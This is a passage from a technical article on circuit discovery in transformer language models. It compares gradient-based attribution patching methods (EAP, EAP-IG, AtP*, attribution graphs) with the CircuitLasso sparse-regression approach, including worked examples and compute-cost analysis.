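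Three passes through the model provide everything in this formula for every component. A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives all the values of $a_{\text{corr}}$, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives all the values of $a_{\text{clean}}$. A backward pass then gives the gradient of $m$ with respect to every activation. It starts from $m$ and applies the chain rule one layer at a time, using the result for each layer to compute the result for the layer before. Each component then requires only one dot product.

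Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, whether there are 144 components or 2.7 billion. For 100 prompt pairs and the 393,216 SAE features of GPT-2 small, attribution patching takes 300 passes, compared with about 39 million for activation patching.

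Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy extended the method to links in 2023 as edge attribution patching (EAP). Patching the link from component $u$ to component $v$ changes only what $v$ receives from $u$. If $x_v$ is the input that $v$ takes from the residual stream, the estimate is

$$\hat I(u \to v) = (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\right|_{\text{clean}} .$$

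Because $x_v$ is a sum of the earlier components' outputs, the gradient is the same for every sender. The researcher can therefore score every link with the same three passes, then build a circuit by keeping the links with the highest absolute scores.

### Saturated attention

The approximation fails when the slope at the clean activation poorly predicts what happens further away. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways this makes attribution patching miss important components.

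Gradient estimates can fail for attention. A head uses the softmax function to convert its scores for the earlier tokens into weights between 0 and 1, and a weight already close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in the score. When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to the logistic curve $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the clean score is 6, which gives a weight of 0.998, and the corrupted key lowers the score to −2, which gives 0.119. The true change in the weight is −0.878. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is $-8 \times 0.0025$, or −0.020, which makes a key that redirects almost all of the head's attention look irrelevant.

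The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and use the gradient only from the attention weights onward. In the example, this replaces −0.020 with the correct −0.878. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. On a factual-recall prompt in Pythia-12B, this fix accounted for most of the improvement in ranking attention components.

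Another remedy is to average the slope over the whole distance between the two activations. The technique, called integrated gradients, comes from earlier work on explaining image classifiers and other networks. With $N$ steps, the estimate becomes

$$\hat I_{\text{IG}}(a) = (a_{\text{corr}} - a_{\text{clean}})^\top \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{corr}} + \frac{j}{N}(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}})} .$$

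Ten steps give −0.915 in the attention example, within about 4% of the true change.

Marks and colleagues found that the plain gradient was accurate for most SAE features in Pythia-70M but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients largely fixed this, and they used ten steps of it to score the features. But changing one component's activation also changes everything after it, so components that depend on one another can't share a pass. The extra compute grows with the number of steps multiplied by the number of stages that the network computes in sequence.

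The version for links, EAP-IG, avoids this by changing the prompt's token embeddings (the vectors that enter the network, one for each token) instead of the internal activations. At each step, it runs the model on a mixture of the clean and corrupted embeddings and takes one backward pass. That pass gives gradients for every link, so the number of passes depends on the number of steps but not on the depth of the network. EAP-IG then averages the gradients over the steps. With a single step, it is the same as EAP.

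Wu and Barez timed how long it took to find and evaluate circuits for multiple-choice astronomy questions in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Each question took 4.3 seconds with 5 steps, 9.5 with 20, and 237.5 with 1,000. The additional steps didn't produce better circuits. Inaccurate slopes probably weren't the main problem for single questions, which would explain this result.

Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues proposed relevance patching in 2025. It keeps the three passes of attribution patching but replaces the gradient in the backward pass with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. For a nonlinear function, a typical rule uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, so a flat stretch of the curve doesn't reduce the coefficient to zero. But the result is no longer a Taylor approximation to the patch,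 and researchers have to compare it with real patches to learn how accurate it is.

### Effects that cancel

The other failure that Kramár and colleagues describe occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair by later layers is one source of such opposing effects.

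Their fix, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the estimate in the example rises from 0.01 to 1.00. GradDrop averages the absolute values of these estimates, so a component that affects the output by any route is unlikely to score near zero. The average is useful for deciding which components to test, but it doesn't estimate the effect of the patch.

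The evidence suggests that cancellation is responsible, but it is incomplete. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons whose rankings GradDrop corrected most. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected if most of the direct effect cancelled out. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

The method with both repairs is called AtP*. GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half as many if one reuses intermediate results. For Chinchilla, which has 80 layers, that is at most 80 extra backward passes, compared with 2.7 billion patched runs. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full method for single prompt pairs. GradDrop helps less over many prompts, because cancellation tends to affect different components on different prompts.

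### Checking the estimates by patching

Kramár and colleagues rank the components by these estimated effects and then actually patch them, starting from the top. This exposes any component whose effect was overestimated. After 1,000 such checks, the actual patches account for most of the total compute, even with GradDrop.

Components that the estimate underrated are harder to catch, because they may be anywhere in the remaining list. Kramár and colleagues look for them by patching random subsets of the remainder. If some component there has a large effect, subsets that include it should change the output more, on average, than subsets that don't. The comparison gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect that the ranking missed. (The calculation assumes that effects within a subset roughly add up.)

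AtP* (Kramár et al., 2024) compared methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the forward passes each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative, including patching components in blocks and in random subsets, and the paper's repairs improved it further. It did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments than on pairs that differed in one clear respect.

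This test has two limits that matter for circuits. Kramár and colleagues checked whether the method ranks components correctly, not whether it estimates the sizes of their effects accurately. They also judged it against activation patching, so even a method with a perfect score would be misleading wherever patching is.

Good scores for single links also don't guarantee a good circuit. For the astronomy questions, Wu and Barez found that circuits made of the top-scoring EAP-IG links were no better than random ones until they included about 100,000 links, a quarter of the model. They attribute this partly to noise in the gradients and partly to scoring each link alone, which ignores how links work together.

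Wu and Barez got much smaller circuits by rewording each question nine times, scoring the links separately for each of the ten wordings, and keeping the circuit that best reproduced the model's answer to the original question. Across nine subjects, circuits with 5,000 links (1.3% of the model) scored about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best of ten random circuits scored only about 0.2 at that size, so having ten attempts doesn't by itself explain the result. But Wu and Barez chose each circuit by the same measure they reported, which inflates the scores. The time per question rose from 9.5 to 132 seconds.

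### Links between features

For SAE features, scoring the nodes remains cheap, but scoring the links brings back part of the cost. EAP can score all links together because it needs the gradient of only one number, $m$. Between two SAE features there may be an entire attention layer or MLP block, so one also needs to know how the receiving feature responds to the sending one. In the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues, the estimated effect on $m$ of a link from feature $u$ to feature $d$ is

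$$\hat I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \; \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \, (u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}}) .$$

The usual backward pass gives $\partial m / \partial d$. The middle factor requires another backward pass starting from $d$, which covers every possible sender but has to be repeated for each receiving feature. For links between one layer's residual stream and the next, Marks and colleagues also subtract the influence that goes through attention and MLP features in between, to avoid counting it twice.

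In the GPT-2 small example, 11 of the 12 layers contain possible receivers, so scoring every link would take 360,448 backward passes per prompt. That is far fewer than 12 billion patched runs, but still far more than three passes. Marks and colleagues reduce the number by scoring the nodes first and computing links only among those above a threshold. If 100 features pass the threshold, about 100 backward passes are enough. However, if the node scores miss a feature, the method also misses its links.

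Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, also need one backward pass per receiving feature, but they give exact values for the links. Their features usually come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, the calculation holds the model's attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on the prompt. Each feature's input is then a weighted sum of earlier features, token embeddings and error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The gradient of a weighted sum is constant, so it gives the direct effect exactly.

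This exactness applies to a model with fixed attention. In the real model, changing a feature can make a later head attend to a different word, and the graph omits this influence. Hanna and colleagues note that such circuits often miss features that matter for attention, and that large error terms can hide important mechanisms.

The number of active features, and so the number of backward passes, grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, while the table of links grows with the square of that length. With 10,000 active features, a full graph takes about 10,000 backward passes and has 100 million entries, which is why Hanna and colleagues' software lets users limit how many features to include. A full graph still takes much less compute than patching each pair of features. But the compute still depends on the number of features, which leaves room to argue that regression needs less.

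### What kind of evidence a gradient is

A gradient gives the rate at which the output would change under an extremely small intervention. Computing it isn't an intervention in the sense of activation patching, because nobody sets an activation to a new value and runs the rest of the network. The rate predicts the effect of a full-sized patch accurately only if the network behaves almost linearly between the original and patched values. Otherwise the prediction can be badly wrong, as it is for the saturated attention head.

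Computing a gradient requires more than observational data. The clean and corrupted activations come from ordinary runs, but the backward pass also uses the network's weights and the exact form of its functions, which recordings of activations and outputs don't contain.

In the earlier toy network, where $A = 2C - B$, regression could not find the direct effect of $B$ on $A$ from prompts that all had $v = 0$. Differentiating $A$ with respect to $B$, with $C$ held fixed, gives the correct effect, −1, from any one of those prompts.

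## Finding dependencies by sparse regression on recorded activations

Regression needs only activations recorded on ordinary runs and the order in which the network computes them. CircuitLasso, the method of Yin and colleagues, regresses each component's activations on those of earlier components, and treats the earlier components with nonzero weights as its inputs in the circuit. The same recordings cover every possible link, so the number of model runs depends on the number of prompts and not on the number of components. The method also doesn't require corrupted prompts.

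### Why it helps to know the order

CircuitLasso takes its mathematics from causal discovery, the field that tries to recover causal graphs from data. The usual target is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which every link has a direction and no path leads back to its starting point. Finding the right one is hard, partly because even ten variables allow about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ DAGs. Finding the best-scoring one is NP-hard in general. The data may also be insufficient to determine the links' directions. If two variables are jointly normal, "A causes B" and "B causes A" can fit equally well, however large the sample.

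A known order settles the directions and makes the search much easier, as Shojaie and Michailidis (2009), in *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs*, showed. Suppose we can number the variables $x_1, \dots, x_p$ so that causes always come before their effects. Then no choice of inputs for $x_5$ can create a cycle or restrict the choice for $x_6$, and the problem splits into $p-1$ separate Lasso regressions, one for each variable after the first:

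$$\hat\theta_i = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{samples}} \Big(x_i - \sum_{j<i} \theta_j x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j<i} |\theta_j| .$$

Each regression should use only earlier variables, because including later ones can produce false links. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and both feed $x_3$. If we regress $x_1$ on both of the others, $x_2$ gets a nonzero weight, because for a given value of $x_3$ a larger $x_2$ implies a different $x_1$. That weight would appear as a link between $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we know the order, we regress $x_2$ on $x_1$ alone and find no link. In a simulation with 50 variables and 100 observations, Shojaie and Michailidis got 8% false positives from a standard method that ignores direction and 1% from the ordered regressions.

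A transformer's fixed order of computation supplies this numbering. In the models that Yin and colleagues consider, attention runs before the MLP within each layer. The order of computation needn't match the order of causes in the world. In GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues found a link from a layer-8 feature for eating to a layer-9 feature for hunger. They describe this as apparently anti-causal, since people get hungry before they eat, but it isn't odd for a network to compute the two in that order.

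### What can go wrong when the order is unknown

Without an order, an algorithm has to rule out cycles by other means. In 2018, Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, found a way to write "this graph has no cycles" as a smooth equation. Let $W$ be the $d \times d$ matrix of link weights among $d$ variables. Their method, NOTEARS, minimises the same kind of score as the Lasso, squared error plus a penalty on absolute weights, subject to

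$$h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d = 0 .$$

Here $W \circ W$ squares each entry of $W$ so that positive and negative weights can't cancel. The diagonals of the powers of $W \circ W$ add up the walks that return to their starting point, and a DAG has no such walks. For two variables with weight $a$ in one direction and $b$ in the other, $h = 2\cosh(ab) - 2$, which is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is zero.

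This replaces a search over discrete graphs with ordinary numerical optimisation, but the problem is nonconvex, so the solver can stop at a solution that isn't the best. *Exploiting Non-Negativity in DAG Structure Learning* (2026) points out the further difficulty that the gradient of $h$ is zero at every DAG. (With two variables, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $2b\sinh(ab)$, which vanishes whenever $ab = 0$.) In practice, NOTEARS often came close to the best possible score on ten-variable graphs, where Zheng and colleagues could compute the exact optimum.

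*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) attributes the method's good results on simulated data to the way variance tends to grow along the causal order in typical simulations, since each variable accumulates variation from its causes and adds its own noise. A least-squares score can use this pattern to find the causal direction. Suppose A has variance 1 and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1, so that B has variance 2. The score for a graph is the variance of the cause plus the variance that remains in the effect after regression, and lower is better. A → B scores 1 + 1 = 2 and B → A scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the correct direction has the better score. If A is instead measured in units ten times smaller, its variance is multiplied by 100. The scores become 101 for A → B and 52 for B → A, so the wrong direction now has the better score.

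In Reisach and colleagues' simulations, more than 94% of directed paths, on average, ran from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. NOTEARS performed excellently on the original data but far worse after they rescaled every variable to the same variance. They also built a deliberately crude method, sortnregress, which sorts variables by variance and then runs a Lasso regression of each on the ones before it. It matched NOTEARS on the original data. In a real dataset of protein measurements, variance agreed with the accepted causal order only 57% of the time, close to chance.

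CircuitLasso is essentially the regression half of sortnregress, with the network's own order in place of the variance order. Yin and colleagues reply to the 2021 critique that variances can't influence the order, because the network fixes it in advance. This is a good answer for the direction of links, but scale still affects which links survive the penalty. A predictor with small values needs a large weight to have the same influence, and the Lasso penalises large weights. To correct for this, Yin and colleagues scale all predictors to the same length before fitting and convert the weights back afterwards.

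### From activations to a graph

For attention and MLP outputs, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on $M$ prompts and record its activations at $L$ locations, each giving a vector of $d$ numbers. On benchmark tasks, Yin and colleagues pool the clean and corrupted prompts and treat them all as ordinary data.
2. Average each activation over the tokens in the prompt.
3. Stack the averages in order of computation. The resulting matrix $X$ has $N = Ld$ rows, one for each component, and a column for each prompt.
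4. Solve
$$\hat A = \arg\min_A \; \|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1, \qquad A \text{ block upper triangular},$$
where the first term adds up the squared errors over all components and prompts.
5. Read a link from component $i$ to component $j$ wherever $\hat A_{ij}$ is nonzero.

The block upper triangular shape enforces the order. With three locations, the matrix is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & A_{12} & A_{13} \\ 0 & 0 & A_{23} \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

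where each block holds $d \times d$ weights. The solver keeps the zero blocks at zero throughout, so no location can depend on itself or on a later one. What remains splits into a separate regression for each component, as in Shojaie and Michailidis's method.

In the toy network from the first section, the penalty shrinks the weights and can remove a real link. Rename B, C and A as $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, so that $x_1 = u$, $x_2 = x_1 + v$ and $x_3 = 2x_2 - x_1$. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose we have unlimited prompts and average the squared error over them. For small $\lambda$, the Lasso gives $x_1$ a weight of $-1 + 1.5\lambda$ and $x_2$ a weight of $2 - \lambda$ in the formula for $x_3$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the weights are −0.7 and 1.8 instead of the true −1 and 2. Once $\lambda$ reaches two-thirds, the weight on $x_1$ is zero and the graph no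 longer includes its link to $x_3$, although the network still uses it.

Averaging over tokens discards the positions at which components were active, so the regression can't distinguish information that stays at one word from information that attention moves between words. It also makes the values depend on the length of the prompt. For example, one SAE feature in GPT-2 small responds to words ending in "-self". Its peak activation is 1.53 in both "Kiss himself." and "This list includes my name on itself.", but its averages are 0.305 and 0.170, because the second sentence has more tokens. The averages of features that each fire once in a sentence all shrink as sentences get longer, so these features can look related when they aren't.

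### How the solver works

Yin and colleagues solve the regressions with FISTA (the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm), which Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009. For a single target component, it works as follows:

1. Set all the weights to zero, or to the solution for a nearby value of $\lambda$ if one is available.
2. Compute the prediction errors on all prompts and move each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error.
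3. Shrink every weight towards zero by a fixed amount $t$, and set it to exactly zero if it would cross over. With $t = 0.1$, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.25 and a weight of −0.04 becomes 0.
4. Start the next round from a point slightly beyond the new weights, in the direction in which they have just moved. This momentum makes the method much faster than repeating steps 2 and 3 alone.
5. Stop when the improvement in the objective is less than one part in a million.

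Step 2 uses the gradient of the regression error with respect to the regression weights. Computing this gradient takes matrix multiplications on the recorded data but no backward pass through the language model. The regression problem is also convex, so the solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, as NOTEARS can.

### SAE features and task labels

A single regression on all earlier SAE features would be enormous, so Yin and colleagues fit one pair of layers at a time. If $Z_i$ holds the token-averaged features at layer $i$, they solve

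$$\hat A_{i,j} = \arg\min_{A} \; \|Z_j - A^\top Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda \|A\|_1 .$$

Their main example is GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of sentences that linguists marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. They regress the features of each layer's final output on those of the layer before. This takes one Lasso fit for each of the 360,448 receiving features, done once for the whole dataset. The gradient method for finding links between features would need 360,448 backward passes for every prompt, unless it discarded most features first.

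Each fit has 32,768 predictors and only 8,551 observations. Without a sparsity penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would typically fit the data exactly, so the penalty largely determines which weights the regression returns.

Adjacent layers are the natural choice because a layer computes its output entirely from the previous layer's output. The formula also allows pairs further apart, but then it leaves out the layers between them. In the toy network, leaving out the intermediate component changed the weight from −1 to +1. Even between adjacent layers, a link may only mean that the residual stream carried the same information forward. For example, Yin and colleagues traced the "-self" concept through features in layers 8 to 12.

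To connect the features to a task, they run one more regression,

$$\hat A_{i,y} = \arg\min_{A} \; \mathcal{L}(y, A^\top Z_i) + \lambda \|A\|_1 ,$$

where $y$ is the label and $\mathcal{L}$ is squared error for numerical labels or cross-entropy for categories. They start from the final-layer features with the largest weights, follow each one to its strongest inputs in the layer before, and continue backwards. For a single sentence, they multiply each final-layer weight by the feature's activation on that sentence, which favours features that were actually active. They name features by looking at the words that activate them and then editing the prompt. Changing "himself" to "him" in one sentence reduced the "-self" feature from 1.35 to 0.

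In the CoLA example, $y$ is the linguists' verdict, so this regression is a sparse probe. It finds features that predict whether a sentence is grammatical, but the model may not use them, since the "latent thought" experiments showed that a model can carry information it doesn't need. This matters less when the fitted classifier is itself the system someone wants to explain, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment on predicting people's professions from their biographies.

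The CoLA probe isn't very accurate either. Yin and colleagues chose $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ because it gave the best accuracy on test sentences, 72.8%, but a fit with almost all its weight removed still scored 69.1%. At the chosen setting, about 14% of the features (roughly 4,600) had weights above 0.41, and the largest weight was 12.3. Keeping every feature with a nonzero weight would give a very large circuit, so the researchers also have to decide how many of the largest weights to follow.

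### What Yin and colleagues claim

Yin and colleagues want only the dependency skeleton, so they use the weights to rank links and warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. They call the linear equations a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. They also don't rely on the theorems that would guarantee recovery of a true causal graph. Those theorems require conditions, such as causal sufficiency, that hold only approximately in a transformer.

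The residual also means something different here than in most statistics. In a study of patients, it includes chance variation and unmeasured causes. A language model's activations are deterministic, so running the same prompt again gives the same residual. Yin and colleagues call it linearization error, the part of the network's computation that a weighted sum can't reproduce. For example, suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, x)$ and $x$ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often. The best straight line has a slope of 0.5 and leaves residuals of 1/6, −1/3 and 1/6. These depend entirely on $x$, though they look like noise. The residual also includes the effects of components missing from the recording and of whatever the SAEs fail to capture.

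A nonlinear variant replaces each weighted sum with a kernel function or a small neural network. Yin and colleagues report that it finds essentially the same skeleton but takes more computation, and they treat the linear version as the standard method.

Yin and colleagues' claim that the skeleton is "conservative" is harder to accept. As they argue, the penalty removes weak dependencies, whether these come from missing components or from real but small effects. But a missing component can also produce a strong false dependency, which the penalty doesn't remove. Their wording is also sometimes less cautious than their stated aims. Their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes the purpose of learning circuits as modelling "causal relationships", and an appendix to the paper describes the fitted matrix in similar words.

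### Matching features by their weights

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) also avoids intervening. It links features in adjacent layers by how strongly their activations correlate. This is close to regression, but it considers each pair alone, so it can link two features just because a third drives both.

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, build their graphs by comparing feature directions from the SAEs' decoder weights, without using activations. For each feature in a layer's output, they find the most similar feature in the previous layer's output, the attention output and the MLP output, using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). If only the previous layer has a close match, the feature probably passed through unchanged. If only attention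 or the MLP has one, that block may have created the feature. Close matches in both the previous layer and one of these blocks suggest that the block modified an existing feature. Some features have no close match in any of the three outputs.

They then tested the matches by intervention in Gemma 2 2B. Removing a feature's closest match switched the feature off much more often than removing one chosen at random from its five closest matches, so the similarities do carry causal information, but they miss many dependencies. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases where a residual-stream feature and an MLP feature together predict a feature in the next layer's output. In Pythia-160M, they found 38,125 cases in which removing the MLP feature changed the target by at least two standard deviations. In 88%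 of these cases, both features had a similarity to the target below 0.7, and in 62% both were below 0.4.

Candidates with high similarity were still more likely to pass the removal test. Of those whose MLP feature had a similarity of at least 0.7 to the target, 70% passed, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. The method missed a smaller share of the strong cases in Gemma-3-4B, where 53.6% fell below 0.7, though Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 top-ranked candidates there. Decoder weights show what direction a feature writes in, but not whether two features are ever active on the same words. Regression can detect features that are active together from the recordings, at least at the level of whole prompts.

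### Tracing a single forward pass

The information flow routes of Ferrando and Voita use both activations and weights. The method starts from the final vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. That vector is a sum, so they score each term by how close it is to the total:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\|y\|_1 - \|z_j - y\|_1,\; 0\big), \qquad y = z_1 + \dots + z_m .$$

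Each term's share is its score divided by the sum of the scores. The method keeps the terms whose share is above a threshold, moves back to the vectors those terms came from, and repeats. It splits an attention head's output into contributions from individual words using the head's attention weights on that prompt and the matrices that determine what the head copies. The result is a graph for one prediction that preserves token positions, whereas CircuitLasso fits one set of links to the whole dataset.

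*Sparse or Dense?* (2026) reuses this tracing procedure on models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It replaces the proximity score with the size of each vector, because the proximity score corresponded poorly with how well the selected links reproduced the model's output.

Ferrando and Voita treat the attention weights as given, so their graphs don't explain why a head attended to a particular word. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a method called ACC++. When a head attends strongly to a word, ACC++ uses the head's combined query-key weight matrix to identify the earlier components responsible, then repeats the process for earlier heads. Makou and colleagues note that the ACC++ circuits for different IOI prompts fall into recurring families. A regression fitted to all the prompts together would merge those families into one graph.

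## Whether regression is cheaper than gradient attribution

Regression avoids backward passes through the language model, but fitting the regression weights also takes computation. Yin and colleagues compare this computation with that of EAP-IG in two propositions. By their formulas, regression takes less computation when prompts are long or when the researcher records few locations, but it can take more on short prompts if the weights have to be precise. Regression was two to eight times faster in their timed tests, which didn't include its most ambitious use, finding links between SAE features in successive layers.

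### The two costs

Take $M$ prompts and $L$ recorded locations, each a vector of $d$ numbers. The location at place $\ell$ in the order has $d$ targets and $(\ell-1)d$ possible predictors. In each round, the solver multiplies the recorded predictors by the current weights, which takes about $M(\ell-1)d^2$ multiplications. Over all locations, this adds up to

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} M(\ell-1)d^2 = \frac{M\,L(L-1)\,d^2}{2}.$$

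The number of rounds depends on how close to the best solution the answer has to be. FISTA's error after $k$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $(k+1)^2$, so getting within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The first proposition multiplies the two:

$$O\!\left(\frac{M\,L(L-1)\,d^2}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right).$$

If we ignore the constant, a tolerance of $10^{-2}$ means 10 rounds and a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ means 1,000.

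The number of operations the gradient method needs depends on the prompt length, $n$ tokens, and on the size of the model. Let $S$ be the number of blocks (each with one attention layer and one MLP), $d$ the width of the residual stream, and $f$ the expansion factor, which is the number of neurons in an MLP divided by $d$. In each block, a forward pass takes about $8nd^2$ operations for the four attention matrices, $4fnd^2$ for the two MLP matrices and $4n^2d$ for comparing and mixing the tokens. A backward pass takes about twice as many.

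Yin and colleagues assume that both methods share one forward pass per prompt, and that EAP-IG needs one more forward pass and one backward pass. That is three forward passes' worth of extra work, or

$$O\!\left(12MS\,n\,d^2(2+f) + 12MS\,n^2 d + MLd\right).$$

The last term covers the scores themselves and is negligible. When the prompt has far fewer tokens than the stream has dimensions, the first term is by far the largest. Requiring it to exceed the cost of the regression gives the second proposition's condition for short prompts:

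$$n > \frac{L(L-1)}{24\,S\,(2+f)\sqrt{\varepsilon}} .$$

The compute for both methods grows in proportion to the number of prompts, $M$, and to the square of the width, $d$, so neither $M$ nor $d$ affects which method needs less.

For prompts much longer than the width, the condition becomes $n > \sqrt{L(L-1)d/(24S\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$. GPT-2 small can't take prompts that long, since its width is 768 and it accepts at most 1,024 tokens.

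### How long a prompt has to be

The thresholds below are calculations from these formulas, not measurements. Take a model shaped like GPT-2 small, with $S = 12$ and $f = 4$, and record the attention output and the MLP output of every layer, so that $L = 24$. The condition becomes

$$n > \frac{24 \times 23}{24 \times 12 \times 6 \times \sqrt{\varepsilon}} \approx \frac{0.32}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}} .$$

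At a tolerance of $10^{-2}$, regression takes less compute than gradient attribution for any prompt of more than about 3 tokens. At $10^{-6}$, it takes less only for prompts of more than about 320 tokens. Sentences in IOI, one of the field's standard tasks, have about 15 tokens, so regression takes less compute on them at the first tolerance but more at the second.

It's unclear which tolerance applies in practice. Yin and colleagues' solver stops when a round improves the objective by less than one part in a million, but the remaining error can be larger than that. Suppose the remaining error, as a fraction of the objective, is exactly $1/k^2$ after $k$ rounds. Each round then improves the objective by about $2/k^3$, which falls below $10^{-6}$ at round 126, when the remaining error is still about $6 \times 10^{-5}$. On that assumption the threshold is about 40 tokens. The solver could need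 far fewer rounds, because it starts from the solution to a similar problem when it can, or more, because the constant in FISTA's guarantee grows when the predictors are strongly correlated.

If the researcher records every layer, regression compares less favorably with gradient attribution in deeper models, because the number of pairs of locations grows with the square of the number of layers, while the compute needed to run the model grows in proportion to the number of layers. With two locations per layer, $L = 2S$ and the threshold is about $S/(36\sqrt{\varepsilon})$.

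| Number of blocks | Threshold at $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$ | Threshold at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 1 token | 42 tokens |
| 12 (GPT-2 small) | 3 tokens | 320 tokens |
| 80 (Chinchilla) | 22 tokens | 2,200 tokens |

Yin and colleagues suggest using the condition to decide how many locations to record, which is probably its best use. Recording 6 locations instead of 24 in the 12-block model lowers the threshold at the strict tolerance from 320 tokens to 17. But a regression that skips locations can produce links that only reflect what it left out.

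The methods also differ in how much detail they return. With 24 locations of width 768, the regression estimates about 163 million weights, one for each pair of coordinates in different locations. EAP-IG normally gives one score for each link between whole heads or MLP blocks. Comparing only the compute they use therefore understates the regression's usefulness to someone who wants links between individual coordinates.

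### Recounting the passes

The proof's count of passes doesn't quite match either method as researchers run it.

On the benchmark tasks, the regression uses the corrupted prompts as well as the clean ones, so each pair of prompts requires two forward passes and gives two observations to fit. The proof allows for only one of each. Plain EAP needs the same two forward passes plus a backward pass, so its extra work over the regression's forward passes is equivalent to two forward passes, instead of the three in the proof. Correcting for both the additional observations and this smaller difference triples the threshold.

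Integrated gradients increase the computation that gradient attribution needs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced EAP-IG with 5 steps, each a forward and a backward pass. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, and adding one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, the total is equivalent to 16 forward passes per pair, 14 more than the regression needs. Wu and Barez used 20 steps, which raises the difference to 59.

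These are the thresholds for the 12-block model after the recount:

| Gradient method | Extra work per pair, in forward passes | Threshold at $\varepsilon = 10^{-2}$ | Threshold at $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As counted in the proof | 3 | 3 tokens | 320 tokens |
| EAP | 2 | 10 tokens | 960 tokens |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 14 | about 1 token | 140 tokens |
| EAP-IG, 20 steps | 59 | under 1 token | 32 tokens |

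All of these thresholds are probably too low, because the regression formula undercounts operations relative to the model formula. The model formula counts a multiplication and its accompanying addition as two operations, while the regression formula counts them as one. Each round of FISTA also needs two matrix multiplications of this size, one to compute the predictions and one to turn the errors into a gradient, but the regression formula includes only one. Correcting both quadruples the regression's operation count and raises every threshold fourfold. Big-O notation ignores constant factors like these, so the proposition can't support the "guaranteed better efficiency" that Yin and colleagues claim for it. It does correctly show how the comparison changes with depth, prompt length and tolerance.

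The term "integrated gradients" also covers methods that need very different amounts of compute. The interpretability benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes a version of EAP-IG that interpolates activations separately for each layer. With 5 steps and 12 layers, it needs 60 forward and backward passes instead of 5.

Treating each attention head separately takes far more compute. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) puts the requirement at 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, at 10 steps each, or about 25 days on one GPU for a single task. The result approaches each head's true patching effect, whereas EAP-IG moves all the components together and so mixes their interactions into the scores. The same paper proposes a correction that needs less compute, based on how the gradient itself changes, which took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on models of 8 and 9 billion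 parameters. Regression saves the most compute compared with these more careful methods, and the least compared with plain EAP.

### SAE features

The case for regression looks stronger with SAE features, because gradient methods then need a separate backward pass for each receiving feature. With $D$ features per layer, fitting one layer's features to those of the layer before costs

$$O\!\left(\frac{MD^2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right).$$

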